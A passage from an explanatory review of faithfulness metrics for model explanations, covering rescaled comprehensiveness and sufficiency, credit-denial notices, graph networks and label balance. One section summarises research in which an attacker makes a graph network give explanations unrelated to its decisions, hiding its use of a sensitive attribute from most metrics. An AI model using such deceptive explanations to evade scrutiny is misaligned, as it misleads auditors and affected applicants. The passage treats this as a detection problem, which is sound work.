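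A narrow beam can miss the best order when words matter only in combination. In the OR model, no single removal changes the output, so a search with a beam size of 1 chooses its first feature arbitrarily. If it starts with *x*₃, it removes *x*₄ next, because that immediately lowers the output by 0.3. It ends with an average of 0.40 instead of the true maximum of 0.60. Underestimating the upper limit makes rescaled comprehensiveness too high. To choose a beam size, Edin and colleagues start at 1 and keep doubling until the limits stay the same for two rounds.

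A beam size of 5 was enough on most of the data Edin and colleagues used. On very short Yelp reviews, where they could also run the exact search, the published scores from the beam search and the exact search differ by at most 0.04. Models trained on AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, needed a beam size of 1,000, although these texts are shorter than the longer Yelp reviews. At that size, a typical 37-word text takes about 1.4 million runs. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models depend on combinations of words, but they did not test this.

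### How rescaling changes the rankings

The main experiment covers five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 contain reviews to classify as positive or negative, AG-News contains news texts, and SNLI contains sentence pairs to classify by whether one sentence follows from the other. Edin and colleagues used twelve publicly available models built on four architectures (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2). Six classify sentiment, three are for AG-News and three for SNLI. They tested eight explanation methods, including attention, Integrated Gradients, LIME, a version of SHAP, and DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers of a transformer. To remove a word, they replaced it with a mask token, or with an end-of-sequence token for GPT-2, which has no mask token.

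The limits varied widely, as they did in the toy models. On the short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but far below it for the BERT model.

Edin and colleagues then computed Kendall correlations between the raw and the rescaled rankings. A value of 1 means that rescaling left the order unchanged. These are the results for the longer texts, with beam search:

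| Dataset | Order of models, comprehensiveness | Order of methods, comprehensiveness | Order of models, sufficiency | Order of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

In nine of the ten comparisons, rescaling changed the order of the models more than the order of the methods. The difference is largest for comprehensiveness on AG-News, with 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Sufficiency on SNLI is the exception, with 1.0 for models and 0.86 for methods.

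The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. On the three sentiment datasets, which have six models to rank, the comprehensiveness rankings changed only moderately. The sufficiency rankings changed more, but many of the scores are nearly tied. On the Yelp reviews, the sufficiency scores for DecompX all lie between −0.01 and 0.05 before rescaling and between 0.01 and 0.05 afterwards, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 can reorder the models.

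AG-News and SNLI have only three models each, and their coefficients don't match the scores that Edin and colleagues plot. A coefficient of 1.0 for sufficiency on SNLI should mean that rescaling kept the models in the same order. But with Integrated Gradients, BERT goes from 0.09 to 0.33 and DistilBERT from 0.17 to 0.16, which reverses their order. On AG-News, the coefficient is 0.25, yet rescaling barely changes the order of the models for the plotted methods. The plots cover only half of the methods, so the other half may partly explain the AG-News coefficient, but they can't explain the SNLI one.

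The plotted scores still contain a clear example of what rescaling can do. This is the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients on SNLI:

| Model | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.32 | 0.71 |

Rescaling reverses the order of the three models. A researcher with only the raw scores would conclude that Integrated Gradients explains BERT much less faithfully than the other two, when it comes closest to the best possible score on BERT.

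Rescaling had more effect on short texts than on long ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model ignores most of the words in a long text, so removing them has no effect and the average hides the differences between models. The linear models show how this could happen. If each had 96 more features with a weight of zero, the perfect explanations would score 0.990 and 0.996 on comprehensiveness, and the 0.15 gap between the models would almost vanish.

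### Why the order of methods mostly survives

Rescaling can't change the order of methods on a single input, because it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number. Shanklin and colleagues rely on this when they rewrite existing metrics in a common form. They allow the scores to shift and stretch by amounts that don't depend on the explanation, since every pair of explanations then keeps its order.

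An average over many inputs is different, because each input has its own limits. In this invented example, two methods explain two texts:

| | Possible range | Method A, raw | Method A, rescaled | Method B, raw | Method B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Text 2 | 0.00 to 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

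Method B ranks above method A on the raw average, but below it after rescaling. Rescaling gives more weight to texts with a narrow range, where word order makes little difference to the output. In the extreme case, a linear model with four equal weights gets 0.625 for every order, so the rescaling formula divides zero by zero. The extra weight on narrow-range texts can explain why the correlations for methods are below 1. Edin and colleagues say that researchers who only rank methods on one model can skip the rescaling, but add that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

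### Comparisons that rescaled scores support

A rescaled score measures how close an explanation comes to the best score available on a particular model, which a raw score alone does not show. Edin and colleagues conclude that studies comparing raw scores across models may need re-evaluation, even when the models are copies of one network trained from different random starting points. They did not recompute the results of the eleven studies they criticise, so it is unknown how many of those conclusions would change.

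Large differences between models remain after rescaling. DecompX, the best method on the Yelp reviews, had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.63 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.29 for a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. Rescaling raises these scores to 0.75 and 0.44. The gap shrinks only from 0.34 to 0.31, so the models' different limits account for little of it. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model breaks assumptions most explanation methods share, such as that features act independently, but they did not test this.

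Edin and colleagues (2025) describe one mechanism that could make this assumption false. When two words carry similar information and a network attends to both, suppressing the attention to one shifts attention to the other, and the output hardly changes. The network then behaves like the OR model. They found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input, depending on the model and dataset. However, they studied newer language models, not the RoBERTa model with the unexplained low score.

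The remaining gap could also come from the limits themselves. The upper limit is the best score on the metric, but the explanation that achieves it may not be the one that best describes the model, particularly if the search exploits unusual model outputs on out-of-distribution inputs. Zhou and Shah also used their beam search as an explanation method. On short film-review sentences, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, the best of the established methods. With a beam size of 1, it still scored 0.717 and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. On a rescaled benchmark, a search for the highest comprehensiveness would score close to 1 on every model simply because it optimises the metric. Zhou and Shah recommend using the search for explanations because it also did well on several other tests.

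One of those tests gives a reason for caution, because the explanation with the best score on the metric was not always the best at finding the words that mattered. Zhou and Shah replaced the labels with random ones and added a sentence to each review that gave away the new label, so an accurate model had to rely on that sentence. The beam search placed 67% of the added words at the top of its ranking, compared with 72% for LIME. When they added sentences to only one of the two classes, the beam search did better than LIME, by 92% to 84%.

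Rescaled comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree about which model a method explains better. SHAP gives the same attributions for the OR and AND models: 0.35 for each feature in the larger pair and 0.15 for each in the smaller one. Its scores nevertheless differ:

| Model | Comprehensiveness, raw | Comprehensiveness, rescaled (higher is better) | Sufficiency, raw | Sufficiency, rescaled (lower is better) |
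|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| AND | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

SHAP gets a perfect comprehensiveness score on the OR model and a lower one on the AND model, and the reverse is true for sufficiency. No other explanation would do better on both scores, because in each model the best order for comprehensiveness differs from the best order for sufficiency. A method's rescaled score can therefore fall below the maximum because of the model's structure, even when the method has made no mistake.

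Practitioners usually want to know whether the best method on one model will also be the best on another, and rescaling helps least with that question. It leaves the order of methods within each model almost unchanged, so two models that rank the methods differently will normally still do so after rescaling. Madsen and colleagues designed their normalised score for comparisons across models and tasks, and found that none of their four methods was consistently better than the others on eight datasets and two architectures.

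Edin and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case when they tested gradient-based methods on seven language models and six datasets. Their own new method, GIM, scored best in most combinations of model and dataset. On film reviews, Integrated Gradients tied with GIM for the best comprehensiveness score on the smaller Gemma-2 model, at 0.60, but came last on the smaller Qwen-2.5 model, where it scored 0.00 and GIM scored 0.83.

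## The case for choosing the test by the explanation's use

Rescaling puts models on one scale, but a researcher still has to choose which score to rescale. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle this choice. People can take a highlighted phrase to mean several things about a model, and each test checks only one of them. On this view, the right test depends on what people will use the explanation for, so a ranking that is correct for one use can be wrong for another, even with the same task, data and model.

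*BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for networks that classify graphs, argues that no single faithfulness measure suits every dataset and type of explanation, so it uses two. Carton and colleagues also doubt that one benchmark can work for all cases.

### One model, two correct answers

A small constructed model shows how two reasonable tests can disagree. It has three features that are either 0 or 1:

$$f(x) = 0.6\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

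With all three features on, the output is 1.0. Suppose an explanation may name only one feature.

| Rationale | Output with the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*x*₁} | 0.6 | **0.4** | 1.0 | 0 |
| {*x*₃} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.4** |

{*x*₁} has the better sufficiency because *x*₁ alone produces more than half of the output. {*x*₃} has the better comprehensiveness because *x*₂ can replace *x*₁, but nothing can replace *x*₃. Both scores are correct, and the conflict remains with longer rationales. {*x*₁, *x*₃} has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but {*x*₁, *x*₂} has the higher comprehensiveness (0.6 against 0.4).

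Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for at least one model and input. Their proof covers three criteria at once, using a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They score three attributions of this output, using the top two features of each as the rationale.

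| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of each individual removal but ranks last on the other two criteria.

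One such case is enough for rank non-equivalence, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen with trained models and real methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't disagree at all when a model simply adds up its features. The sufficiency of a rationale is then the total contribution of the features outside it, and its comprehensiveness is the total contribution of the features inside it. The two always sum to the same number:

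$$\text{sufficiency} + \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(\text{empty input})$$

A rationale that does better on one score must therefore do better on the other. The two scores can rank rationales in opposite orders only when features interact, as *x*₁ and *x*₂ do.

Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified three assumptions behind existing faithfulness tests: that parts of the input contribute independently to a prediction, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar. They did not endorse these assumptions. They found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature, only tests of properties that researchers expected good explanations to have.

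### What people take a highlight to mean

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg went further and called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Their main example is a type of system that first selects some words and then predicts from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction.

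Suppose such a system is given a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. The selecting component has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. It has also learned from human rationales, which avoid citing a country's name as a reason, so it passes on only the word "disappointed". The predicting component receives that word and outputs "negative". The highlight is faithful in the accepted sense, because the predictor received nothing else. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the prediction, and the highlight doesn't show that.

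The example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that real selectors pass on hidden information. They trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system on IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For a system that trains its two components separately, it was right only 54% of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

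They list six claims that a reader could reasonably take a highlight to make:

- The text supports the decision.
- The system selected it after deciding.
- It is sufficient for the decision.
- The system selected it without regard to the decision.
- The system selected it before deciding.
- It includes all the information behind the decision.

Sufficiency relates to the third claim, and comprehensiveness is closest to the last. The claims can't all be true, because a system can't select the text both before and after it decides. Jacovi and Goldberg group them into two readings. A highlight can be a summary, made before the decision and containing everything needed for it, or evidence, offered afterwards to support it.

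Whether a highlight must be complete depends on its use. A person who disputes a decision may complain that the model ignored an important sentence, and that complaint makes sense only if the highlight contains everything the model used. A partial highlight is enough for someone who only wants to see that the text offers some support for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system that predicts from the full text, then selects words, and then checks that those words alone give the same prediction. This guarantees supporting evidence but not a complete highlight, so it would not serve the person disputing the decision.

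### Eight tests in one form

Shanklin and colleagues extend this idea from highlights to the tests themselves. They rewrite eight existing criteria in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional. Each criterion is a combination of three choices:

1. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which to run the model.
2. The assessment is a rule for how far each response of the model counts in the explanation's favour.
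3. The aggregation is a way to combine the assessments into one number.

The three choices together are a faithfulness specification, written Σ:

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

Here *e* is the explanation, *x* is the input, and *s* is the model's score for the output being explained. Each comparison *ω* comes from the distribution *ν* and yields an altered input *x*′. The assessment is *ℓ* and the aggregation is 𝒜, usually an average. Criteria for which lower is better have their sign flipped, so that higher is always better.

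Sufficiency uses one comparison, the input reduced to the rationale, and its assessment is *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*). In the constructed model, {*x*₁} gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and {*x*₃} gets −0.6. Comprehensiveness uses the input without the rationale, and its assessment is *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′), which gives 0 for {*x*₁} and 0.4 for {*x*₃}. AOPC uses the same assessment as comprehensiveness but makes a comparison at each step of the deletion.

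The eight criteria fall into three families:

| Family | What has to be true of a faithful explanation | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution's numbers predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support and invariance | The identified features are enough for a high score, or disturbing the other features changes little | Sufficiency, insertion AUC, PGU |

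Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of features and correlates the resulting drop in the model's output with the sum of those features' attributions. Insertion AUC starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in the explanation's order of importance, and averages the model's score as they are restored.

The functional covers only tests that leave the model unchanged. Tests that retrain it, such as the measure by Madsen and colleagues, fall outside.

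### Why better measurement would not settle it

Tests of the same thing can disagree for several reasons. Researchers may hold rival concepts, as they do with fairness and privacy. They may share a concept but define it in different ways. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness metrics disagree mainly for the second reason, which they call specification.

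Measurement error can't explain why the two rankings conflict in the constructed model, because all its scores are exact. Better estimates of sufficiency would therefore not remove this kind of conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight criteria share a standard of accuracy, which counts against treating them as rival concepts. Each one tests an explanation against the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. They also argue, without relying on the eight criteria, that only a definite claim can be accurate, and neither a rationale nor an attribution comes with one. A rationale could mean that the prediction depends on the selected features or that those features are enough for it. An attribution could be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or just a way to pick the top few. The explanation's purpose has to determine which claim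 it makes.

The second argument is stronger. The eight criteria share a standard partly because the functional admits only criteria that use the model's outputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation has a rival concept of faithfulness, and the functional would have excluded any criterion based on it. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models. They also allow that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, may be matters of specification in one setting and measurement in another.

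### Reasons for refusing a loan

If an explanation's purpose has to determine which test to use, we should be able to see it do so in a real case. Shanklin and colleagues chose the notices that US creditors must send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the regulation forbids creditors to omit any factor that was a principal reason for the rejection. But creditors don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the regulation doesn't prescribe a method for selecting reasons.

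The procedure they examine comes from the bank Wells Fargo. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that predicts the probability of default. They work with its log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a higher value is worse for the applicant. The procedure has four steps:

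1. Group closely related features into factors, such as several measures of late payment.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the applicant and the reference among the factors, using a version of SHAP with the reference as its only baseline.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, the last step of the bank's procedure picks the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. By using this procedure, the bank therefore commits itself to a particular test of faithfulness, and we can ask whether the setting supports that test.

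The choice of reference profile can change which factor ranks as the main reason for a credit decision. In an invented example, each year of missing credit history adds 0.2 to the log-odds and each recent credit inquiry adds 0.3. An applicant has two years of history and four inquiries. Compared with a strong profile of fifteen years and no inquiries, history contributes 2.6 and inquiries 1.2, so history is the main reason. Compared with a barely approved profile of four years and one inquiry, history contributes 0.4 and inquiries 0.9, so inquiries are the main reason.

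Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short. One of the regulation's two example methods also supports this choice, because it compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. This legal support is weaker than the other two grounds, because the regulation's second example uses the average of all applicants.

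Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but use a much safer one in their illustration, which uses simulated data and a neural network. The model refuses anyone with a default probability above 0.25. The reference has a probability of 0.016, and one refused applicant has 0.294. In log-odds, the applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold, so about 93% of the gap that the procedure divides was irrelevant to getting approved. The procedure attributes 59% of the gap to a short credit history and 36% to inquiries. These two factors interact little in the model, so fixing either one would probably have been enough for approval.

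A reference at the threshold has practical drawbacks. Nair and colleagues note that the nearest point on the threshold differs between applicants, which makes the method harder to explain to customers, and that its position is estimated from data.

The setting helps less when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of the available credit) add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

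| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley rule divides the joint effect equally, so a notice that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the two unnamed factors would help the applicant more than correcting either named one. If the utilisation figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

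Scoring whole notices increases the conflict. Six notices with two reasons are possible, and the table scores each in log-odds on four tests. Correcting a factor means returning it to its reference value. Comprehensiveness is the fall in log-odds when the applicant corrects both named factors. Sufficiency is the fall when the applicant corrects the other two, so a low value means that the named factors are enough to keep most of the risk.

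| Notice | Average Shapley share (higher is better) | Average effect of correcting one named factor (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | **2.75** | 2.75 | 5.5 | **4.0** |
| History and utilisation | 2.00 | **4.00** | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and either history or utilisation | 2.50 | 3.50 | **7.0** | 6.5 |
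| Inquiries and either history or utilisation | 2.25 | 3.25 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Three kinds of notice each rank first on at least one test. The notice in the second row is best for an applicant who can fix only one thing, and the notice in the third row is best for one who can fix two.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would not be a safe general rule either. Shanklin and colleagues give the opposite case, in which a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad. Correcting one factor then changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. The Shapley rule avoids this problem and also avoids counting one joint effect twice. These advantages matter for dividing up a gap fairly, but under the regulation the creditor must give principal reasons and need not measure each one's share. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open and leave the choice of assessment and aggregation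 to future work.

The choice of how to group features comes before any of these. A second applicant in Nair and colleagues' illustration has a default probability of 0.858. Without grouping, the two largest contributions are the number of accounts past due (1.85) and the amount past due (1.71), with credit history third (1.57). After grouping, late payments count as one factor (4.48) and credit history moves up to second (1.79). But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that blaming a whole block of credit-card features does not tell the applicant whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

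### The same problem in graph networks

The disagreement also occurs outside credit models, which have a few dozen features at most in these examples. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found it in graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and connecting edges, such as molecules. An explanation here is a part of the graph, and seven existing metrics all alter the graph inside or outside that part and measure how much the output changes. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, changing the choice of alterations can move a score across its entire possible range.

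They also measured how stable three networks' outputs were when the explanation stayed in place and the rest of the graph changed. These networks produce their own explanations, so the results rank models, not explanation methods. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The graphs are synthetic, and the unfamiliar ones have a different background structure from the training data.

| Network | Familiar graphs, background replaced | Familiar graphs, edges deleted | Unfamiliar graphs, background replaced | Unfamiliar graphs, edges deleted |
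|---|---|---|---|---|
| LECI | **81** | 82 | 83 | **88** |
| GSAT | 78 | **84** | 76 | 79 |
| CIGA | 65 | 73 | **85** | 86 |

The top-ranked network changes with the alteration on both kinds of graph. Some gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs (up to 9 points), so individual reversals may be noise. On a handwritten-digit dataset, the order stayed the same in all four conditions.

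A perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a standard graph network never gives two different graphs the same internal representation, the only perfectly faithful explanation of how it classifies a graph is the whole graph. That explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned. Someone who wants a short explanation has to accept an imperfect score, and how imperfect it can be depends on the explanation's use.

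They advise matching the strictness of the test to the stakes. The test should allow any change outside the explanation if someone might tamper with the input, but deleting edges is enough if only minor changes are likely. If the user cares about the order of all the classes, the test should compare the full set of probabilities. Otherwise, it can compare only the predicted class.

Some metrics are unsuitable even when the test is chosen by use. Azzolin and colleagues show that several metrics can't detect padding, meaning irrelevant edges in an explanation, because they delete the whole explanation at once. If a prediction depends on a single edge, deleting that edge has the same effect as deleting it along with fifty irrelevant ones. Another common metric, which deletes each edge with a fixed probability, has the same flaw. When Azzolin and colleagues enlarged GSAT's explanations from 30%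 to 90% of the graph, that metric rose slightly, from 18 to 21, while their replacement, which deletes a fixed number of edges, fell from 54 to 34. A metric that misses padding is a poor choice for any use that needs a concise explanation.

### The risk of a flattering test

A shared benchmark prevents researchers from picking the test that suits their method. Choosing the test by the explanation's use seems to let them do so again, and this may do the most harm where explanations have legal force. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) note that a bank and an applicant refused a loan have opposing interests. The bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest, and it controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions,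 yet SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single true reason against which an outsider could check the bank's choice.

The freedom to choose a test adds to this. In the example with four problems, a lender that would rather not draw attention to credit history could adopt the Shapley rule, send the notice about late payments and inquiries, and truthfully report that the notice had the highest possible score.

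Shanklin and colleagues answer that whoever evaluates an explanation should report the full specification and the justification for it, so that others can challenge both. Azzolin and colleagues likewise argue that a faithfulness score means nothing unless the reader knows how the evaluator altered the input and measured the change, so banks must not withhold these details.

Disclosure helps most where one choice already suits the setting better than the others. An auditor who learns that a lender used a very safe reference profile can object that the notice should explain what separated the applicant from approval. The auditor has less basis for objecting to how the lender handled interactions, because there are good arguments for both the Shapley rule and individual effects. For choices like this, it would be safer for a regulator to fix the specification before lenders compute any explanations.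 Methods could then be compared on equal terms, as on a shared benchmark, but only for that kind of notice.

Even a fixed, public test must be able to catch a dishonest explanation. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can make a graph network produce explanations unrelated to its decisions, for instance to hide its use of a sensitive attribute, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect them. The paper proposes a new metric that detects such explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude, more radically, that a society unwilling to leave the bank any discretion should forbid opaque models for such decisions and require ones that people can inspect directly.

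## How label balance changes scores and rankings

Even when a faithfulness test is agreed on, its score is an average over many inputs, so it depends on how many come from each class. Suppose nine in ten comments on a website are harmless and the rest are personal attacks. A classifier trained on them may output "harmless" unless the text contains signs of an attack. Deleting any words from a harmless comment then hardly changes the output. Almost any explanation of a "harmless" prediction will therefore look sufficient, and none will look comprehensive.

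Carton and colleagues found such a case in WikiAttack, a collection of Wikipedia comments labeled for personal attacks. One comment reads "makes sense . have a good one ." It contains no attack, so the annotators marked nothing and its rationale is empty. The empty rationale scored 0.971 on sufficiency (higher is better in their version) and 0 on comprehensiveness.

### The null difference

To correct for this, Carton and colleagues measure what the model outputs when it receives no text at all. The null difference is the fall in the model's confidence in its prediction when an empty input replaces the full one:

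$$\text{NullDiff} = \max(0,\; m(x) - m(\varnothing))$$

Here *m*(∅) is the probability the model gives the originally predicted class on the empty input. The null difference is small when this probability is already high and large when the model predicts the class only with evidence from the input. It depends on the balance of classes in the data, the model's learned bias terms, and how well its probabilities are calibrated.

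The normalised scores use the null difference as their scale:

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{\text{Comp}(r)}{\text{Comp}(x)}$$

Suff(∅) is the sufficiency of an empty rationale, and Comp(*x*) is the comprehensiveness of a rationale that contains the whole input. Higher is better for both scores, and both denominators equal the null difference. When no value needs clipping, the formulas reduce to:

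$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{m(r) - m(\varnothing)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{m(x) - m(x \setminus r)}{m(x) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Normalised sufficiency is the share of the null difference that the rationale restores on its own, and normalised comprehensiveness is the share that disappears when the rationale is removed.

In this invented example, one model classifies two comments. On an empty input it gives 0.95 to "harmless" and 0.05 to "attack".

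| | Harmless comment | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full comment | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Confidence on an empty input | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.95 (the rationale is empty) | 0.70 |
| Raw sufficiency | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Null difference | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0 | 0.76 |

For the attack, the calculation is (0.80 − 0.15)/0.85 = 0.76. Raw sufficiency ranks an empty rationale above one that carries most of the evidence, and normalisation reverses the order.

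Raw comprehensiveness has a different problem, which is that the null difference limits it. Removing a rationale can hardly lower the predicted class's probability more than removing the whole text does, so the maximum is about 0.03 for the harmless comment and 0.85 for the attack. If all comments resembled these two, a method that always reached the maximum would average 0.11 on a test set with 90% harmless comments and 0.44 on one with equal classes, although its normalised score would be 1 on both.

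### Which class gaps normalisation removes

Carton and colleagues applied the correction to human rationales from six datasets, using a RoBERTa classifier for each. Because the rationales came from people rather than explanation methods, the results show how the metrics behave but do not rank the methods.

On WikiAttack, the human rationales cover less than 5% of the average harmless comment and 35% of the average attack. Raw sufficiency was nevertheless higher for harmless comments than for attacks. Normalisation reversed the order, and harmless comments then scored much lower, which is consistent with their low comprehensiveness.

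On FEVER, where the model decides whether a source supports or refutes a claim, removing the rationale affected "refutes" predictions more than "supports" predictions. Carton and colleagues considered two explanations. Refuting evidence might be more distinctive, or the model might predict "supports" by default, so removing the evidence would change those predictions little. Normalisation made comprehensiveness scores about equal for the two classes, which favours the second explanation.

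The gaps on Movie Reviews and MultiRC remained after the correction. Human rationales were still more comprehensive for negative reviews than for positive ones, and for false answers than for true ones. Length doesn't explain the gaps either, because the rationales are similarly long in both classes. Carton and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from how the task's meaning interacts with what the model learns, but they did not test this.

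A model can favor one label even when the labels in its dataset are balanced. The three classes in e-SNLI are equally common, but the model learned a strong bias towards "neutral", the label for sentence pairs where the second sentence neither follows from nor contradicts the first. Carton and colleagues think this bias contributes to the differences in scores between classes. Rationale length may also contribute, since people marked nearly 40% of the words as the rationale for "entailment" but only 16% for "neutral".

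Counting a dataset's labels shows whether they are balanced, but detecting a model's lean toward one label requires running the trained network on inputs with little or no evidence. Balancing the training labels may reduce that lean, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will give every label equal probability on an empty input.

### Balanced data with one unresponsive class

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with explanation methods in place of human rationales. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, they tested five methods on classifiers of time series, which are sequences of measurements. Two of their four datasets, FordA and FordB, have almost equal numbers of examples in each class, and the researchers also drew 300 test examples per class. Their degradation score, like ABPC in M4, is the average gap between the two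 deletion curves. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

They also computed a version with a penalty for uneven performance. With two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the class scores. If the classes are equally large, this has a simple meaning:

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2} = \min(a, b)$$

The penalised score is just the score on the worse class. These are the results for FordA with a network called InceptionTime, where zeros replace the removed points:

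| Method | Average score | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.149 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Gradients | −0.096 | −0.197 |

On one class, the top four methods are indistinguishable from each other and from a random ordering. Feature Occlusion, which hides parts of the series and records the change in output, averages 0.205 across both classes, so it must have scored about 0.41 on the other. Its whole lead comes from that class. Publishing only the averages would make this look like a ranking over the full dataset.

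Baer and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to associate the replacement value with one of the classes. Writing zeros into a series would then push the output towards that class, so the output for a series already in that class would not fall. This resembles what happens with the harmless comments in WikiAttack, but here the effect appeared without label imbalance. The scores did depend on the replacement value. On FordA and FordB, a constant of 0.5 often gave the best penalised scores, while negative constants mostly gave negative scores.

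The penalty counts a gap between classes as a fault, but a method may in fact explain one class better than another. *Explanation Bias is a Product*, for instance, reports that methods highlight more function words and punctuation in sentences without a causal claim, which have no causal signal to find.

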